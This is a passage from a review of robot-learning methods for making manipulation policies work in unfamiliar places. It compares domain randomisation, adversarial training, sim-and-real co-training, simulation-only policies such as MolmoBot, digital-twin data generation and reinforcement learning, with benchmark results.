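Trials at the same site also tend to succeed or fail together, because they share a camera position, a table and often the same operator. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per site and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes at the same site. Suppose *ρ* is 0.1 and an engineer runs 30 trials at each of ten sites. These 300 trials contain about as much information as 77 independent ones. Doubling the number of trials at every site raises this only to 87, while spreading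 the original 300 over 20 sites raises it to 125. An engineer with a limited budget therefore learns more about how a robot will do in unfamiliar places by visiting more sites than by repeating trials at the same ones.

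## Training methods that reduce the loss

Recording 100 demonstrations at every new site can make some policies reliable there, but an operator has to return whenever the site or the task changes. Most training methods are meant to avoid this by exposing the policy to changes in advance. They work best for changes that the developer anticipated.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains a policy in simulation under randomly varied appearance and physics. Let ξ be one complete set of simulator settings (textures, lights, camera position, friction and so on), and let *p*(ξ) describe the ranges from which the developer draws them. Training looks for the network weights θ that minimise the average loss

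E_{ξ∼*p*}[*L*(θ, ξ)],

where *L*(θ, ξ) is the policy's loss in a simulator with settings ξ. In behaviour cloning, this is the error on demonstrations from that simulator. In reinforcement learning, it is the expected reward with its sign reversed.

Tobin and colleagues introduced domain randomization under that name in 2017. They trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with random, deliberately unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. The method aims to vary the simulated images so widely that real camera images fall within the range of variation seen in training.

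If the training ranges are too narrow, the real robot falls outside them, and the training objective doesn't limit its errors there. Ranges that are too wide do harm when the right movement depends on a setting the policy can't observe. For example, a push that slides a block 10 centimetres at a friction coefficient of 0.3 slides it 15 centimetres at 0.2 and 7.5 at 0.4. A policy that gets only one push must use a single speed, which will be wrong for most blocks, but one that can watch the block and push again can correct for the friction. Wider ranges of textures are less of a problem because texture doesn't change the right movement, though they still take longer to learn.

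An average success rate can also hide failures. If dim kitchens make up 2% of the sampled settings, a policy that always fails in them loses only 2 percentage points of average success.

Small contact errors can remain even after randomised training. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, trained a grasping policy this way with a rigid simulated gripper. When the real table was 6 millimetres higher than expected, the rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7% of trials, and the robot made a safety stop in 53.3%. With the same policy, a gripper that yields on contact lifted the object in 63.3% of trials and reduced safety stops to 16.7%. For errors this small, switching to softer hardware may take less work than more training.

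### Extra demonstrations in altered scenes

Developers can also randomise scenes around existing demonstrations, as Fei and colleagues did to make the LIBERO-Plus training set. They collected 4,000 successful runs each with new textures, lighting, camera positions, instructions and image noise, and 2,400 with distractor objects. More than 20,000 remained after filtering. They then continued training a version of OpenVLA-OFT that had already learned all four LIBERO suites. These are its percentage success rates on the benchmark:

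| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Image noise | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Layout | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| Starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Instruction | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| All tasks | 67.9 | 79.5 |

The camera tasks account for about half of the overall gain. The policy must have learned to produce the right movement from many viewpoints, so its earlier failures came largely from the training data rather than a limit of the network.

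However, the same software generated the training and test scenes. Fei and colleagues made the two sets differ by changing the textures and noise settings and shifting the camera angles by 5°, which is only about 9 centimetres for a camera one metre from the scene. The 92.8% result therefore shows that the policy can interpolate between viewpoints like those it has seen, which is useful to a developer who knows roughly where the cameras will be. The result is weak evidence of how the policy would handle changes that the software did not simulate.

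The starting-pose tasks are a better test of that, because the extra demonstrations contained no new starting poses. Success on these tasks rose by only 8.6 points, and some of that gain may come from 100,000 further training steps. The policy still failed 70% of these tasks.

### Training on the most harmful changes

Random sampling spends as much training on harmless changes as on harmful ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, instead search for the changes that hurt the policy most. In simplified form, their training loss for a recorded action *A* and observation *o* is

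*L*(*A*, *o*) + max_δ *L*(*A* + δ, *o*) + *L*(*A*, ω(*o*)).

The first term is the usual loss of π0, the vision-language-action model (VLA) used as the starting point. In the second term, δ is the small action error, within a fixed limit, that raises the loss the most. In the third, ω alters the image or instruction without changing the task, so the correct action stays the same.

An algorithm for multi-armed bandits, the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, selects ω. At training step *n*, it picks the alteration *i* with the highest value of

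*r*ᵢ + α√(log *n* / *n*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ is the amount by which the alteration raises the loss, *n*ᵢ is how often the algorithm has picked it, and α sets how much the second term counts. The first term favours harmful alterations, and the second brings back neglected ones in case they have become harmful.

Guo and colleagues tested the policy on LIBERO with 17 perturbations and compared it with ordinary π0 and a version trained on randomly chosen alterations. Averaging their success rates by kind of perturbation gives:

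| Perturbation | π0 | Random alterations | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (5 kinds) | 44.5 | 44.3 | 53.3 |
| Camera images (6) | 62.6 | 69.9 | 90.0 |
| Surroundings (3) | 74.8 | 67.2 | 76.9 |
| Instructions (3) | 80.9 | 69.3 | 88.5 |
| All 17 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 76.6 |

Training with random alterations made the policy better at handling damaged images but worse at handling changed instructions and surroundings, so its average performance did not improve. Guo and colleagues suggest that the policy overfitted to a few easy perturbations. RobustVLA improved performance under all 17 perturbations and still succeeded in 95.5% of unperturbed rollouts, compared with 96.0% for π0.

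Almost half of RobustVLA's total gain comes from tests with dead pixels and random image grain. Its success rate with an external force on the arm, which training did not include, rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. None of the 17 perturbations moves the camera or the target object, so the results give little evidence about two of the most harmful changes.

The method also helped on a physical arm. Guo and colleagues trained π0 and RobustVLA to pick up a bowl, then tested them with changed lighting, added objects, badly calibrated motors, damaged images and garbled instructions. With 25, 50 and 100 demonstrations, π0 succeeded in 37.5%, 60.0% and 65.0% of trials, and RobustVLA in 92.5%, 92.5% and 95.0%. Quadrupling the demonstrations helped π0 less than the new training loss did. The image damage was the same as in the simulated tests, so this result again comes partly from familiar perturbations.

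### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Co-training combines the large quantity of simulated demonstrations with the realism of a few physical ones. *HyperSim* (2026) writes the loss as

*L* = α*L*_sim + (1 − α)*L*_real,

where α is now the probability that the next training example comes from simulation. The best value can be surprisingly close to 1. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025), a humanoid picking up and placing a cup did best with 99% simulated examples, and an even split was worse. Going beyond 99%, to 99.5% and 99.9%, lowered success from 95% to 60%.

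The sizes of the datasets suggest why an even split can be a poor choice. Suppose a developer has 100 real demonstrations and 9,900 simulated ones. With α = 0.5, training uses each real demonstration 99 times as often as each simulated one, and the network may memorise the real ones. With α = 0.999, only one training example in a thousand shows the real robot. The best ratio therefore depends on how much data of each kind the developer has, and the developer has to find it by testing.

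*Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025) reports that co-training on real and simulated demonstrations made a robot hand better at moving objects within its grasp. Adding 10,000 simulated demonstrations to the real ones raised the success rate from 73.3% to 93.3%. Training in simulation first and then fine-tuning on real data gave only 76.7%. More real data stopped helping after about 200 demonstrations.

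Training in stages had a higher success rate in another experiment. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) used simulated demonstrations, demonstrations by people without a robot, and 80 demonstrations from the real robot. In conditions outside the training distribution, the policy succeeded in 75% of trials when fine-tuning on real-robot data came last, 55% when all three sources were mixed from the start, and 45% when the mixture left out simulation. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the four-success difference between the first two could be chance, and neither staged nor mixed training is clearly better in general.

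Adding simulated data can help one policy and not another. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), increasing the simulated data from the same amount as the real data to five times as much raised Diffusion Policy's real-robot success from 60% to 80% on one task and from 30% to 50% on another. Another policy, ACT, never succeeded at either task with any mixture. Adding real data to simulated data does not always help either. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid on 100 real demonstrations per task combined with 400 or 800 simulated ones, and the robot succeeded in 28 and 32 of 60 trials, respectively. On the one task where the paper makes the comparison, both mixtures did worse than 800 simulated demonstrations alone. The paper suggests that remaining differences between simulated and real images limited the benefit of mixing.

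Most of these co-training experiments measure success on tasks for which the policy had real demonstrations, so they provide stronger evidence that co-training saves operators time than that it helps a robot work in an unfamiliar room.

### Policies trained only in simulation

A policy trained only in simulation can work in real rooms, which suggests that the sim-to-real gap is not fixed. *MolmoB0T* (2026), a paper from the research institute Ai2, tested MolmoBot, a policy that learned only from simulated demonstrations. The task was to put an object such as a banana or a mug in or on a container, with about a minute per attempt. MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2% of 120 physical trials in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office. π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded in 39.2%.

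Ai2 used scripted planners to produce its 1.7 million demonstrations in about 94,000 simulated environments. The software varied the lighting, textures, friction and mass, and placed the external camera anywhere around the workspace, 20 to 80 centimetres away. It also added errors of up to 2 centimetres to the planners' movements, so the demonstrations included recoveries. If a planner dropped an object, it tried again, and these retries had three times the usual weight in training. Ai2 puts the computing cost at 1 to 2 cents per demonstration, or roughly $17,000 to $34,000 in total.

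Simulated tests show which losses this variety removed. These are success rates at picking up an object, over 1,000 rollouts per condition:

| Test scene | MolmoBot (%) |
|---|---|
| A few kinds of object | 93.5 |
| Many kinds of object | 66.8 |
| Many kinds of object, different renderer | 64.0 |
| Many kinds of object, different renderer, randomly placed camera | 63.7 |

Placing the camera randomly made almost no difference, although moving the camera causes many VLAs trained on LIBERO to fail. A much wider range of objects lowered success by 27 points. MolmoBot also struggled with precise placement, leaving an object correctly positioned next to another in only 20.2% of rollouts.

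*MolmoB0T* attributes MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 to data, but its own comparison suggests that the network mattered at least as much. Ai2 also trained a copy of π0's architecture entirely on simulated demonstrations. This copy succeeded in 46.5% of the physical trials, 7 points more than π0.5, a difference that could be due to chance. MolmoBot, which uses a different pretrained network and also receives an earlier image, scored 33 points higher than the copy. The copy significantly outperformed the original π0, which was trained on real data, and this is better evidence for the value of the simulated data.

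To find out what kind of variety matters, Ai2 trained more policies on smaller datasets. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 improved physical grasping. Adding more kinds of objects helped in simulation but soon stopped helping on the robot, and adding more simulated environments had little effect in simulation or on the robot. The pretrained vision network may already supply enough visual variety. But each physical result comes from 30 trials, which could reveal only large effects. Repeating the experiment with real rooms would be much more expensive. DROID, one of the most varied physical datasets, covers 564 environments.

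MolmoBot shows that training in simulation alone can produce a useful policy for real rooms, but not that the gap between simulation and reality has disappeared. Most of the physical tasks involved grasping and releasing rigid objects, which simulators reproduce fairly well. When a mobile robot tried to pull open real doors, it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, though hardware faults contributed to the failures.

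### Simulated copies of the robot's workplace

A developer who knows where a robot will work can simulate that place instead of thousands of others. Sato and colleagues' system, DREAM, generates demonstrations in a simulated copy of the workspace. A language model translates the instruction into goals and success tests, and a planner produces 50 demonstrations. The software then adapts these to new object positions, discards failures and renders the rest as they would appear in the robot's cameras.

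The researchers fine-tuned two VLAs on up to 1,000 generated demonstrations per task, or on up to 100 that a person had recorded by teleoperation. These are the success rates on the physical robot with the largest dataset of each kind:

| Task | Policy | Teleoperated (%) | Generated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block into bowl | π0.5 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Block into bowl | SmolVLA | 73.3 | 80.0 |
| Two fruits onto plate | π0.5 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
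| Two fruits onto plate | SmolVLA | 26.7 | 6.7 |

Each figure comes from 15 trials, so each of the three gains is one extra success, and the loss is three fewer. Over all four rows, each kind of data led to 40 successes in 60 trials. The results support the claim that generated data can replace teleoperation on these tasks, but not that it is better. SmolVLA failed on the fruit task with 500 generated demonstrations and did no better with 1,000.

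DREAM takes less time overall than teleoperation when a developer wants more than 73 demonstrations of the block task or 168 of the fruit task. It needs 36 minutes for the block task and 95 for the fruit task before it produces its first demonstration, mostly for planning, and then a few seconds for each one. But a generated demonstration is less useful than a teleoperated one, because it contains unnecessary wrist rotations and other redundant motion.

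The copy reproduces one workspace and its calibrated cameras, and Sato and colleagues did not test the effect of later moving a lamp or a camera. World Labs is pursuing the same approach. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes the company's software, which turns one real task into many simulated variations, but gives no success rates.

### Separating the object from the skill

More varied data makes shortcuts less reliable, and a policy's structure can make them harder to learn. Tsagkas and colleagues designed w²VLA to receive the object and the skill separately, for example "banana" and "rotate 90°". A pretrained network that stays fixed during training marks the object in the camera images. The part that produces movements receives this location first and then the skill. During training, the researchers also hide the other visual features half the time, so the policy can't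 rely on an object's appearance to guess what to do with it.

The researchers tested this on a physical SO-101 arm. In each of four scenarios, the policies learned two skills, each with its own object, from 16 demonstrations per skill. The test then swapped the objects. Each trial earned a point for choosing the right object, one for the right behaviour and one for completing the task:

| Policy | Original pairs (% of points) | Swapped pairs (% of points) |
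|---|---|---|
| w²VLA | 95.1 | 91.7 |
| π0.5 | 95.8 | 38.2 |
| OTTER | 93.8 | 30.6 |

π0.5 and OTTER, another VLA, usually reached for the right object but repeated the movement they had learned with it. In one scenario, w²VLA's score on swapped pairs fell from 94.4% to 58.3% without the hidden features in training, so the separate inputs alone did not prevent the shortcut.

Structure can also introduce a weakness. w²VLA lost 78.8 points on LIBERO-Plus when the camera moved because it relies on object locations in the image. Tsagkas and colleagues propose converting these locations to three-dimensional coordinates, which would stay the same when the camera moves.

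They also argue that more data and larger models cannot practically solve shortcuts. The swapped-pair test supports this claim for fine-tuning on a few demonstrations. Their LIBERO-Plus results are less favourable to it, because π0.5, which has far more parameters and pretraining, lost 12 points on average across all seven kinds of change, while w²VLA lost 19.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning lets a policy practise in states that its own mistakes produce. In an early controlled comparison, *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), Jijia Liu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA in simulation with reinforcement learning and with imitation learning. Reinforcement learning did better with unfamiliar objects, unfamiliar instructions and changes that affect the movement, such as new starting poses. The two methods were about equally robust to visual changes.

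Reinforcement learning in unchanged scenes doesn't seem to be enough to reduce the loss. RIPT-VLA applies reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT after ordinary fine-tuning. It runs several rollouts from the same starting scene and strengthens the actions in those that do better than the others. In tests by Fei and colleagues, RIPT-VLA succeeded in 97.5% of rollouts in unchanged scenes and 68.4% of the altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus, compared with 97.1% and 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. With new starting poses, RIPT-VLA succeeded 31.2% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 31.9%.

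One likely reason is that a strong policy has little left to learn in easy scenes. RIPT-VLA discards a starting scene if every rollout from it succeeds or every one fails, because there are no differing outcomes to compare. If a policy succeeds 97% of the time and each scene gets eight independent rollouts, all eight succeed in 78% of scenes. The policy would learn more from harder scenes, as long as it sometimes succeeds in them.

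Changes in starting pose also reduce the performance of the reasoning model that Tang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, although it handles swapped objects far better than π0.5 does.

### Real data, simulation or better structure

Researchers disagree about which of these approaches will make robots reliable in unfamiliar places. Kyle Vedder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence argues for simulation in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, a 2026 essay. Vedder expects robot learning to follow language models, which first imitate huge amounts of text and then improve through reinforcement learning. Imitation alone leaves a model confidently wrong and prone to causal confusion. Reinforcement learning scores the outcome of a whole attempt, which penalises a model that cannot recover from its mistakes. Having people correct a robot on every new task,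 as in DAgger, would take too much labour. Vedder therefore proposes rebuilding real scenes in conventional simulators, training the model there and then returning to the physical robot.

The main objection is that a robot practising in a simulator learns the simulator's rules. O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, argues that a policy trained in a simulation written by coding agents adapts to the engine's assumptions instead of to the friction, gear play and sensor noise of a real machine, so developers still have to test it on hardware. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, notes that the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and transferred the result without changes, but that this strategy works less well for many other tasks. Neither article replies to Vedder, but both identify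 a weak point in the comparison with language models. A simulated grasp only approximates a real one, whereas a program that checks a sum during training applies the same arithmetic that a user will.

Other writers put more weight on real data. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* argues that tools for collecting demonstrations cheaply were a bigger step than Diffusion Policy, an influential learning method, because robotics lacked data. *from world models to the landscapes of robotics research* points out that simulators are far from reproducing the disorder of real places or the way people and robots interact, and describes relying entirely on real data as one pragmatic response.

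Robots already at work may not supply the variety that training needs. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that few deployments regularly produce new situations. Homes are the clearest exception. When a robot gets stuck in a home, companies such as 1X can have a remote operator take over, but collecting the right demonstrations this way is slow and difficult.

The experiments so far favour training in simulation for moving rigid objects, where MolmoBot outperformed a policy trained on real data. They do not yet support it for fingertip grasps, soft materials or tight fits, where simulated contact is least accurate. Vedder's proposal depends on better contact models or on policies that tolerate the errors in current ones. *MolmoB0T* recommends keeping real demonstrations for tasks that are hard to simulate or script.
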